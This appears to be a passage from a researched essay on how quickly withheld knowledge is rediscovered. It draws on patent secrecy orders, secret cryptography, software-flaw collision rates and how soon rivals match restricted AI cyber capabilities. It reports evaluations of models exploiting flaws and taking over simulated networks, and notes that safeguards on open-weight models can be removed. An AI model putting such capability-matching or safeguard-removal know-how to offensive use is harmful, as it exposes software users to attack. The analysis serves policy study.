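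Secrecy also drove some inventors away. For every additional ten percentage points of a patent owner's wartime applications in a field that the government ordered secret, the owner's chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 fell by 2.7 percentage points, or by 6.7 points if the owner was small. Some owners may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts it, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. This is evidence that secrecy does not leave the rediscovery rate unchanged. By withholding results and discouraging inventors, the government seems to have left outsiders with fewer tools and reduced the number of people searching.

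Gross also tested whether the orders had kept the inventions secret by tracking 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents through other patents and books. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than the others, and then their use jumped. If outsiders had been reinventing these things and writing about them, the words should have spread earlier.

However, that doesn't measure reinvention. A rival might have described the same invention in different words, or applied for a patent and received a secrecy order too. Citations don't reliably show reinvention either, because a later inventor can cite an earlier patent whether they built on it or repeated it.

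De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, compared inventions kept secret under the Invention Secrecy Act, the peacetime law that Congress passed in 1951, with similar inventions that were not secret. They found far fewer follow-on inventions after the secret ones, measured by both citations and later patents with similar text. If other inventors had quickly produced the same things anyway, the gap in similar patents should have been small. The result therefore counts somewhat against rapid reinvention, although this study, like the previous one, would miss rivals whose own applications were still secret.

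### The intervals together

The table lists the cases with usable dates. Most entries for the number of searchers are rough, because nobody counted the people who tried and failed.

| Finding | First reached | Found again | Interval | Outside searchers | Goal known outside? | Possible leaks or clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released per fission | Columbia, March 1939 | Paris, April 1939 | 3 weeks | One rival laboratory | Yes | Cable revealed that Columbia had results |
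| Feasibility of a reactor | June 1939 | Four countries by February 1940 | Up to 8 months | Several national groups | Yes | Earlier open papers |
| Carbon as a moderator | United States, spring 1940 | Not by Germany during the war | Over 5 years | German programme | Yes | None known |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Probably few | No | None known |
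| Cocks's method (RSA) | GCHQ, November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | More after June 1976 | From June 1976 | None known |
| Williamson's key exchange | GCHQ, 1974–76 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months | Probably few | Partly | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1988–90 | 14 to 16 years | Few, then at least three groups | No | Published design of DES |
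| Hydrogen bomb design | United States, tested 1952 | Tests in 1955, 1957, 1967 and 1968 | 3, 5, 15 and 16 years | One programme per country | Yes | Spying, fallout, hints |

Most of these intervals are closer to the three to six years that Merton's list suggests than to the 28-year half-life implied by Clancy's rate of 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate, only 15 per cent of secrets would be rediscovered within six and a half years, and 33 per cent within sixteen. But these findings were more important than the ordinary ideas that Clancy's rate covers.

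Knowing what to look for seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of searchers. The two cryptographic findings that took longest to rediscover were ones that outsiders did not know they could look for. The main exception is carbon, where one mistaken measurement stopped the search. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is worth checking elsewhere.

### Why the table cannot give an average

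Averaging the intervals would be a mistake because the table probably leaves out findings that are still secret. Ellis writes that professional cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only when there is clearly nothing more to gain from keeping it. Usually that means someone else has already published it. A GCHQ discovery from 1970 that nobody has found since would probably still be secret. A researcher quoted in EPFL's *New study on the impact of patent disclosure on follow-on inventions* makes the same point about patents: "We usually do not observe inventions kept secret".

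The error can be large. Suppose an agency made 100 discoveries in 1970, each with a rediscovery rate of 2.5 per cent a year, and in 1997 released only those that outsiders had found by then. It would release about 49. A historian would calculate an average of 12 years to rediscovery from these, while the true average for all 100 would be 40. If the rate were 20 per cent a year, the agency would release nearly everything and the historian would find an average of about 5 years. An eightfold difference in the rate would therefore produce less than a threefold difference in the historian's averages.

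The patent records have a similar gap. Gross identified 8,475 applications with secrecy orders, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The other 2,122 were either abandoned or still secret. Two applications on cryptography became patents only in 2000.

The intervals in the table may also be too long, because they end with the first rediscovery that became public. Another country's codebreakers may have secretly discovered public-key cryptography or differential cryptanalysis before the academics did.

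This problem affects the fission cases less because American forces captured German research reports at the end of the war, and these show what the German physicists failed to find as well as what they found. Without the reports, nobody could have known that a wrong measurement had kept the Germans from finding the correct figure for carbon.

To estimate the rate of rediscovery properly, a researcher would need to count every finding that an organisation withheld in some period, including those nobody has rediscovered. The rate is the number of rediscoveries divided by the total number of years the findings stayed secret during the study. Suppose ten secrets were followed for twenty years, and outsiders found four of them after 2, 5, 8 and 15 years. Those four stayed secret for a total of 30 years and the other six for 120, so the rate is 4/150, or about 2.7 per cent a year. Counting only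 the four, which stayed secret for an average of 7.5 years, would suggest a rate five times as high.

The wartime patents could provide such a count. Gross notes that the patent office still checked secret applications against later ones for claims to the same invention, although it told applicants of any match only after the secrecy had ended. If the average order lasted two years, a rediscovery rate of 2.5 per cent a year would have produced about 550 matches among the 11,182 secret applications, and a rate of 20 per cent about 3,700. Even incomplete records should be enough to distinguish the two rates.

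## Software vulnerabilities: measured rates of rediscovery

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as reveal private data. Researchers can measure rediscovery better for these flaws than for most other secrets, because many people search the same code and report what they find to its maintainers. The maintainers log each report, so when two people report the same flaw, which security researchers call a bug collision, the log shows the time between the reports. Other people sell flaws privately instead of reporting them, and their records show how long a flaw stays secret when its finder wants it to.

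Interest in collisions comes from the question of whether an intelligence agency that finds a software flaw should use it to break into foreign computers or tell the software's maker, who will issue a correction called a patch. If the agency keeps quiet, its own citizens, who often run the same software, remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. American agencies weigh these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, the security researchers Trey Herr and Bruce Schneier argue that the chance of rediscovery should be a key part of the decision. There was little hard evidence about that chance until 2017.

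### Exploits from a private stockpile

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied software flaws that their finders had kept secret. A zero-day is a flaw for which the maker has not released a patch. A private research group, which the report calls BUSBY, provided records of 207 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart think the collection is fairly typical of what a technically sophisticated government might hold.

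By March 2016, outsiders had disclosed the flaws behind 75 of these exploits, and BUSBY had disclosed another 8. The public still did not know about 79. Programmers had removed 21 by accident while rewriting the code, and Ablon and Bogart could not establish the status of the other 24.

Ablon and Bogart had the dates to estimate how long 127 exploits, 63 of which outsiders had found, stayed secret. The estimated average was 6.9 years (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. None of the exploit developers they interviewed thought that leaks or customers' operations had exposed the flaws they exploited, so outsiders probably rediscovered most of the 63 independently.

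Ablon and Bogart also calculated what share of a stockpile outsiders find in a given period, since an agency would presumably throw out flaws that had become public. The median was 5.76 per cent for a year and 0.87 per cent for 90 days.

The two main results seem to conflict. If outsiders found 5.76 per cent of the remaining flaws each year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of 0.145 a year, so outsiders would find about 13.5 per cent of the remaining flaws each year.

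Part of the difference arises because the stockpile Ablon and Bogart used for the yearly figure included exploits of unknown status and exploits whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. These made up roughly 29 per cent of the stockpile in a typical year, and without them the yearly figure would be about 8 per cent instead of 5.76. The yearly figure is also a median, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it, whereas every discovery affects the average life.

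The true rate probably lies between the two. The estimate of average life omits the exploits of uncertain status, and BUSBY withheld an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. If many of those were still secret, including them would lengthen the average.

Exploits faced the highest risk of discovery in their first year, when outsiders found 26 of the 127, a rate of about 0.23 a year. Outsiders found another 37 later, at about 0.11 a year. Ablon and Bogart judged the rate to be roughly constant, given the uncertainty in their estimates. But we would expect the rate to fall as exploits age if, as with scientific findings, some flaws are much easier to find than others.

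Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictors of whether a flaw would have a long or short life. Flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read, lasted 6.5 years on average, and those in closed software lasted 6.9. Seven of the nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders became public, after an average of only 1.4 years. Perhaps other people could easily find what one outsider had already found, but seven cases are too few to be sure.

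Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that once somebody discloses a flaw in one part of a program, many others search that part for more. An experienced developer can sometimes find a flaw just from hearing which piece of code contains it.

A low collision rate does not settle whether a government should keep the flaws it finds secret. Ablon and Bogart point out that collisions may be rare because flaws are hard to find, in which case keeping one secret exposes the public to little risk. Collisions may also be rare because flaws are so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one. In that case disclosure protects people only modestly, since an attacker can usually find another. Either explanation is a reason to keep the flaw secret. But even a small chance that an adversary finds it may be unacceptable if the damage would be severe enough.

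### Duplicate reports to software makers

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicates among flaws reported to the maintainers of four products: the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that websites use for encryption. Most of the 2,679 flaws were of high or critical severity. A flaw counted as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it independently, and one of them could be the company's own staff or testing software. Each rediscovered flaw counted once, however many duplicates it had.

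By this rule, 340 flaws, or 12.7 per cent, were rediscovered at least once. The share was 21.9 per cent for Android, 14.0 for Firefox, 10.8 for Chrome and 3.5 for OpenSSL. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

The 12.7 per cent figure replaced an earlier estimate of 15 to 20 per cent within a year, which Herr and colleagues gave in an abstract dated March 2017 that described more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. Schneier (2017), in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave the same numbers when he announced the published paper in July. That month Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted two mistakes. They had relied on Chrome's labels for duplicates, although many of the duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system and some came from people who had reported the same flaw twice.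 They had also applied their rate to a guess at how many flaws the US National Security Agency held, and suggested that rediscovery of those flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

For the October revision, Herr and his coauthors checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and dropped the calculation about the agency. Herr had told CyberScoop in July that agencies should keep fewer flaws, or examine them more aggressively, if the rediscovery rate was as high as the paper estimated. The corrected rate weakens that argument a little, but it is still higher than most earlier estimates.

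Those estimates of the rediscovery rate ranged from about 1 to 9 per cent. As Herr and colleagues recount, Andy Ozment counted Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one discoverer, and found a rate of just under 8 per cent. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found 4.6 per cent for Chrome in 2013. A 2015 simulation by Katie Moussouris and Michael Siegel gave 9 per cent for immature software and less than 1 per cent for mature software. Most of this work set no clear time limit, so the percentages are hard to convert into yearly rates.

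### Why the two 2017 studies differ

Herr and colleagues thought the RAND figures were too low. Within three months of a flaw first being reported, other people had also reported it in 9.5 per cent of cases for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android. RAND's figure for 90 days was 0.87 per cent.

Much of this gap arises because the studies measured from different starting points. Herr and colleagues followed each flaw from its first report, when the risk of rediscovery is highest. RAND's 0.87 per cent describes a stockpile of mixed ages, in which many of the easily found flaws had already become public. Ablon and Bogart's data on new exploits give a fairer comparison. Outsiders found about 21 per cent of these exploits in the first year, close to the figure for Android. If the risk was steady during that year, they found nearly 6 per cent in the first 90 days. Even if none of the 80 exploits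 missing from the estimate of average life became public in its first year, the first-year share would be about 13 per cent.

The remaining differences have several causes. People who sell exploits may look for different flaws from those who report flaws, and search by hand while the others use automatic testing. About 60 per cent of BUSBY's flaws affected closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues chose open-source products. Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also pay for reports of flaws, which probably attracts more searchers.

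The number of duplicate reports also depends on how quickly maintainers patch a flaw. Once they publish a patch, which may happen within a week for an open-source project, later finders have little reason to report the flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, notes that slower patching leaves more time for rediscovery. It concludes that flaws are easier to find in development releases than in stable ones, although more people report flaws in stable releases. Testing seems to remove the easily found flaws before most users receive the software.

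Measured rates also depend on how completely projects record duplicate discoveries. In April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL for years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta. The OpenSSL data include just 57 flaws and two recorded duplicates, so a few omissions like this could change the rediscovery rate substantially.

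Neither study directly measures how often adversaries rediscover a flaw and keep it secret, which is what an intelligence agency most wants to know. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, critics of government secrecy worry about such adversaries, whereas RAND measured how often flaws became public. Herr and colleagues offer limited evidence from tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the National Security Agency. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had found and used one before the software's maker patched it. They warn against treating this as a rate of 20 per cent, because nobody outside the agency knows how representative the five were.

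### The rates as half-lives

The table converts each result to a half-life using the constant-rate formula. For the duplicate reports and the earlier estimates, the conversion treats the overall percentages as one-year rates. This probably makes the half-lives of reported flaws too long, since many of those flaws were patched in much less than a year.

| Measurement | Found again | Period | Rate per year | Half-life |
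|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, first month | 13.9% | 1 month | 1.80 | 5 months |
| Chrome, first month | 6.9% | 1 month | 0.86 | 10 months |
| Android, all duplicates | 21.9% | 1 year | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| Firefox | 14.0% | 1 year | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| RAND, from the average life | 13.5% | 1 year | 0.145 | 4.8 years |
| All four products | 12.7% | 1 year | 0.14 | 5.1 years |
| Chrome, all duplicates | 10.8% | 1 year | 0.11 | 6.1 years |
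| Highest earlier estimate | 9% | 1 year | 0.09 | 7.3 years |
| RAND, median yearly collisions | 5.76% | 1 year | 0.06 | 12 years |
| OpenSSL | 3.5% | 1 year | 0.04 | 19 years |
| Lowest earlier estimate | 1% | 1 year | 0.01 | 69 years |

The half-lives run from 5 months to 69 years, but the extremes are the least useful. The shortest come from first-month rates, which apply only to new flaws and fall quickly, and the longest comes from the 1 per cent rate in a simulation of mature software. Most of the others lie between about 3 and 12 years, well below the 28 years that Clancy's rate implies for an ordinary research idea.

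The RAND data are the best guide for flaws that are deliberately kept secret. Ablon and Bogart estimate that half of such flaws become public within about 5 years of discovery. The risk of disclosure was about 21 per cent in the first year and about 10 per cent in each later year, so a flaw that had survived its first year had a half-life of about 6 more years. An agency with a stockpile of flaws should therefore be more confident in the secrecy of its older flaws than of its newest ones, provided that outsiders haven't gained better search methods.

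### AI tools and duplicate reports

That condition may no longer hold. People with little expertise can now use large language models to search code for flaws. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now receive hundreds at once.

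Many of these reports are worthless, but maintainers also see more people finding the same real flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Clemens Lang, a security engineer at the software company Red Hat, has seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw during its embargo, when maintainers keep it secret while they prepare a patch. Lang (2026) was responding on a security mailing list to a suggestion that maintainers treat any flaw found by a language model as already public.

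The clearest figure comes from Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported by more than one person. That implies that a bug's secrecy has a half-life of about 5 months if the duplicate reports arrive within three months, or about 20 months if they take a year.

A third is well above the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect of AI. Their figure mostly covers severe flaws, and less severe ones had more duplicates even in 2017. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, gave them duplicate rates of 16.9 per cent for its most serious category and 28.1 and 25.8 per cent for the next two. Bagnall's estimate is rough, covers one project and has no earlier count for comparison. ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure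 in the LLM Age*, disputed that there was a problem, saying that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project without hearing that any was a duplicate. However, ROI AI has a commercial interest in the question because it uses AI to analyse software.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports a small test of how easily other models could find six bugs linked to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Three models each made three attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeded only if the model identified the right location, cause, trigger and likely effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts and found three of the six bugs at least once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in one attempt, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not succeed in any.

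The 18 attempts with GPT-5.5 cost about $61, or $12 per success, so an attacker could afford to try many more times. But the most successful model missed half the bugs, which is evidence against treating every bug an AI system finds as public knowledge. The tasks also seem to have focused on particular source files, so the models probably had much less code to search than someone starting with a whole program.

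Shared tools also make searchers less independent. Two people who give the same model the same code are likely to get similar answers, as are two people who run the same automatic test. Herr and colleagues counted rediscoveries made with a common tool as genuine, because an attacker can use that tool too. Counting them is reasonable when estimating how long an AI-found flaw will stay secret. It is less useful for a flaw that an expert found by an unusual method, which may remain hidden however many people run the same model.

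More frequent duplicate discoveries make an embargo harder to justify. One contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) pointed out that if the second finder is an attacker, the attack may begin while the maintainers are still keeping the vulnerability secret. In favor of embargoes, Bagnall noted that language models also make it easier to work out an attack from a published patch, so it has become more important for everyone to install the patch at the same time, which requires some secrecy beforehand.

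### From flaws to scientific findings

People searching for vulnerabilities have advantages that scientists often lack. A program has a limited amount of code, and experienced searchers can be confident that it contains flaws. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines before thorough review, although only some of these are security flaws. Searchers can also usually test a suspected flaw by running the program. The measured rates should therefore apply best to scientific findings that many people are looking for and could easily check. They are probably too high for an idea like public-key cryptography, which few people outside GCHQ had any reason to seek.

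Scientific findings are more exposed to rediscovery over long periods than software flaws are, because nature does not change as software does. Programmers accidentally removed about a tenth of BUSBY's flaws, and nobody can rediscover those flaws in the current versions of the programs. Later researchers, including those with better tools, can still find a law of nature or a chemical process that was kept secret.

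Maintainers can patch a software flaw, whereas a dangerous scientific finding may have no remedy. This is the most important difference between the two, because maintainers need secrecy only until users have installed the patch. If Chrome's developers release a patch one month after the first report, the chance that somebody else has reported the flaw by then is about 7 per cent. At RAND's average rate of 0.145 a year, a finding that must stay secret for twenty years has about a 94 per cent chance of rediscovery.

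## How soon restricted AI capabilities have been matched

An AI developer or a government can withhold the method for building a model, access to a finished model, or the computing power needed to build one. Of these, only a withheld method resembles the secrets of GCHQ and IBM. A rival can rediscover a company's secret training technique by experiment, much as Rivest, Shamir and Adleman rediscovered Cocks's way of encrypting messages.

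A finished model is a file of many billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer has adjusted through training. Nobody will arrive at the same numbers independently, but a rival can steal the file or train a different model that does the same jobs about as well. Limits on computing power, such as export controls on advanced chips, can delay even a company that knows exactly how to train a model, because it may have to wait until it can buy enough chips or manage with fewer.

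Whether a restricted capability has been matched also depends on who can use the matching model. OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep their weights private and let people use their models over the internet, where the company can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. If a competitor builds an equally capable model and controls it in the same way, the capability is still partly restricted. It is no longer restricted once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer can't withdraw such a model and that users can remove its safeguards.

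### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and described its design in a paper. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced his own version in June and then decided not to release it. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

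OpenAI had published its method, so the six months between its announcement and the Brown release are weak evidence of how long a secret method would last. Gokaslan and Cohen needed computing power, a similar collection of text and a reason to do the work.

OpenAI held back more about o1, which it previewed in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the model reason at length before answering. But it did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned in a similar way, and explained how it had trained the model.

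R1 was not clearly as good as o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but one that does not fully catch up with closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The full o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.8, and an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2, a difference well within the margin of error. By that measure, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched the full o1 in less than six months.

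GPT-4 kept its lead for longer. On WeirdML, no open-weight model matched it until Meta released Llama 3 405B in 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release.

### How far open-weight models trail now

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The time since that date averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

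The test for "significantly better" favours the open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag would have been six months. Epoch AI also thinks its figure may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading companies don't always release their best models.

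This kind of lag is also shorter than the time a developer has a given level of capability to itself. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6, just above GPT-5 (150.0), which was then more than eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. By best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier at its release. But a company that had wanted to keep GPT-5's level of capability from open-weight users would have succeeded for about eight months, because GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had fallen just short of that level two weeks earlier.

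*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) avoids this problem by counting from the date any closed model first reached the same score. On another composite index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but at the time GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model scored 60.

General scores may also be a poor guide to the abilities that companies restrict. AISI therefore compared models on 70 short cyberattack tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

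AISI also ran the models on simulated computer networks, which require an attacker to complete a long series of steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has only a few such networks. It combines the results into a lag of 4 to 7 months, but warns against inferring the lag in other capabilities from this figure. It also doesn't expect the figure to predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

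Later tests support that caution. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2, but according to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI jointly found that it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on its cyber index as of 16 October 2026, at a level that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

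### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected companies use the model to secure their own software and offered up to $100 million in credits for this work.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended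 target.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same network in 2 of 10 attempts. For the 23 days between Anthropic's announcement and AISI's report, the restricted model had been the only one to pass the test. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded on 5 May that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

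But OpenAI had matched only an early version of Mythos Preview. Later in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 now finished it in 3. The newer version also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference between 3 and 6. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides better evidence because it combines about fifteen benchmarks. On that measure, the version that Glasswing companies received was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

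These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can write an attack for a flaw it already knows about. The advance in finding flaws is less clear. AISLE, a security start-up, says some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, had already used other AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. So Anthropic may have had a lead of several months in writing attacks but very little lead in finding flaws.

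### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began reaching users on 3 September 2026, with safeguards blocking its most dangerous abilities. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* explains that the public version can review code for weaknesses but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a sample attack. Without those safeguards, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

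OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives the 100 per cent score. That is the maximum, so if OpenAI's figure is comparable with other companies' results, OpenAI had at least equalled Mythos Preview on that benchmark within five months.

It isn't clear whether another company had matched Astra in turn by December 2026. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed all 12 tests on AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra passed 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. OpenAI made all three models, so this doesn't show that a rival could do the same. A fair comparison would put a rival's model through the same tests with its safeguards off, since the versions sold to the public refuse much of the work. In mid-October,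 the best open-weight model was still at a level that closed models had reached months before Astra.

OpenAI has meanwhile loosened the restriction. On 5 November it introduced a model for finding and fixing security flaws, and it offers the model to trusted defenders through its Daybreak programme (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

| Capability | First shown | Matched by | Interval | Who could use the match |
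|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | Brown University researchers, August 2019 | 6 months | Anyone |
| GPT-4, on WeirdML | March 2023 | Llama 3 405B, 2024 | Over a year | Anyone |
| o1-preview's style of reasoning | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Anyone |
| Claude Opus 4.6, short cyber tasks | February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months | Anyone |
| Claude Opus 4.5, simulated networks | November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months | Anyone |
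| Early Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 23 days | OpenAI's customers, with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber skills | September 2026 | Unclear | At least 6 weeks for open-weight models | |

### Why these lags are not rediscovery rates

If rivals matched AI capabilities at random and at a constant rate, an average lag of four months would imply a rate of 3 a year, about twenty times RAND's rate for the rediscovery of hidden software flaws. Rivals would match 22 per cent of capabilities within a month, and 5 per cent would remain unmatched after a year. The measured lags of open-weight models vary less than that. They look more like a fairly steady delay between developers making the same progress than like random waits for a discovery.

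The second team to reach a result has often started work before the first team announces it. OpenAI can't have developed GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, because it released the model 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and companies need months to train and test such a model. GPT-5.5 would presumably have come out on the same day even if Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos Preview. The 23 days measure how far ahead Anthropic was when both companies had nearly finished. The Leiden and Irvine teams were in the same position when they deposited their protein structures a week apart.

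DeepSeek had more to learn from its rival, because OpenAI's preview of o1 revealed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning for longer and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do so. Other laboratories then knew that the approach was worth the money. DeepSeek may already have been working on a similar method, so nobody can say how much time the announcement saved. DeepSeek took four months to match o1, but a method that its discoverer had kept completely quiet would probably take longer. DeepSeek then published its own method, which made every later match easier.

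Rivals can also acquire some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. This is closer to a leak than to rediscovery, because they don't have to discover how the stronger model's developer produced those abilities. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 trails so far on cyberattacks. That would make sense if American models refuse to write attacks, because rivals would then have no examples from those models to train on.

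The lag behind a tightly restricted model such as Mythos Preview may be longer than the published averages, unless rivals are already close to building a comparable one. Most of the closed models in Epoch AI's and AISI's comparisons were on sale to the public, so rivals could study and copy their outputs for months. Outsiders can do much less with a model that only selected companies may use.

Researchers who change employers also take with them their knowledge of methods and failed experiments, even if the company keeps its model weights on a secure server. In April 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho asked whether Chinese and open-weight developers could keep up with the leaders, and named distillation and talent as two ways they might.

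All of these channels make the lag shorter than it would be if rediscovery were truly independent, while a shortage of chips makes it longer. A laboratory that worked out a method on its own in the first month might still need a year to get enough computing power to use it, and the date of its model would then make the method look harder to rediscover than it was. The comparisons also omit any capability that a developer has never announced. Such a capability would be the closest AI equivalent of GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography, and benchmarks cannot show how long it stays secret.

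### What a delay of a few months is worth

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues against trying to indefinitely stop the spread of AI models that could help terrorists and criminals. She thinks tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards can't work for long, because the cost of reproducing a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, keeps falling. A restriction on that capability therefore gets harder to enforce every year. Restrictions on the frontier are different because they apply to whichever models are most advanced at the time, and these need enormous amounts of computing.

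Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI put the delay at a year or less for models that fit on consumer hardware.

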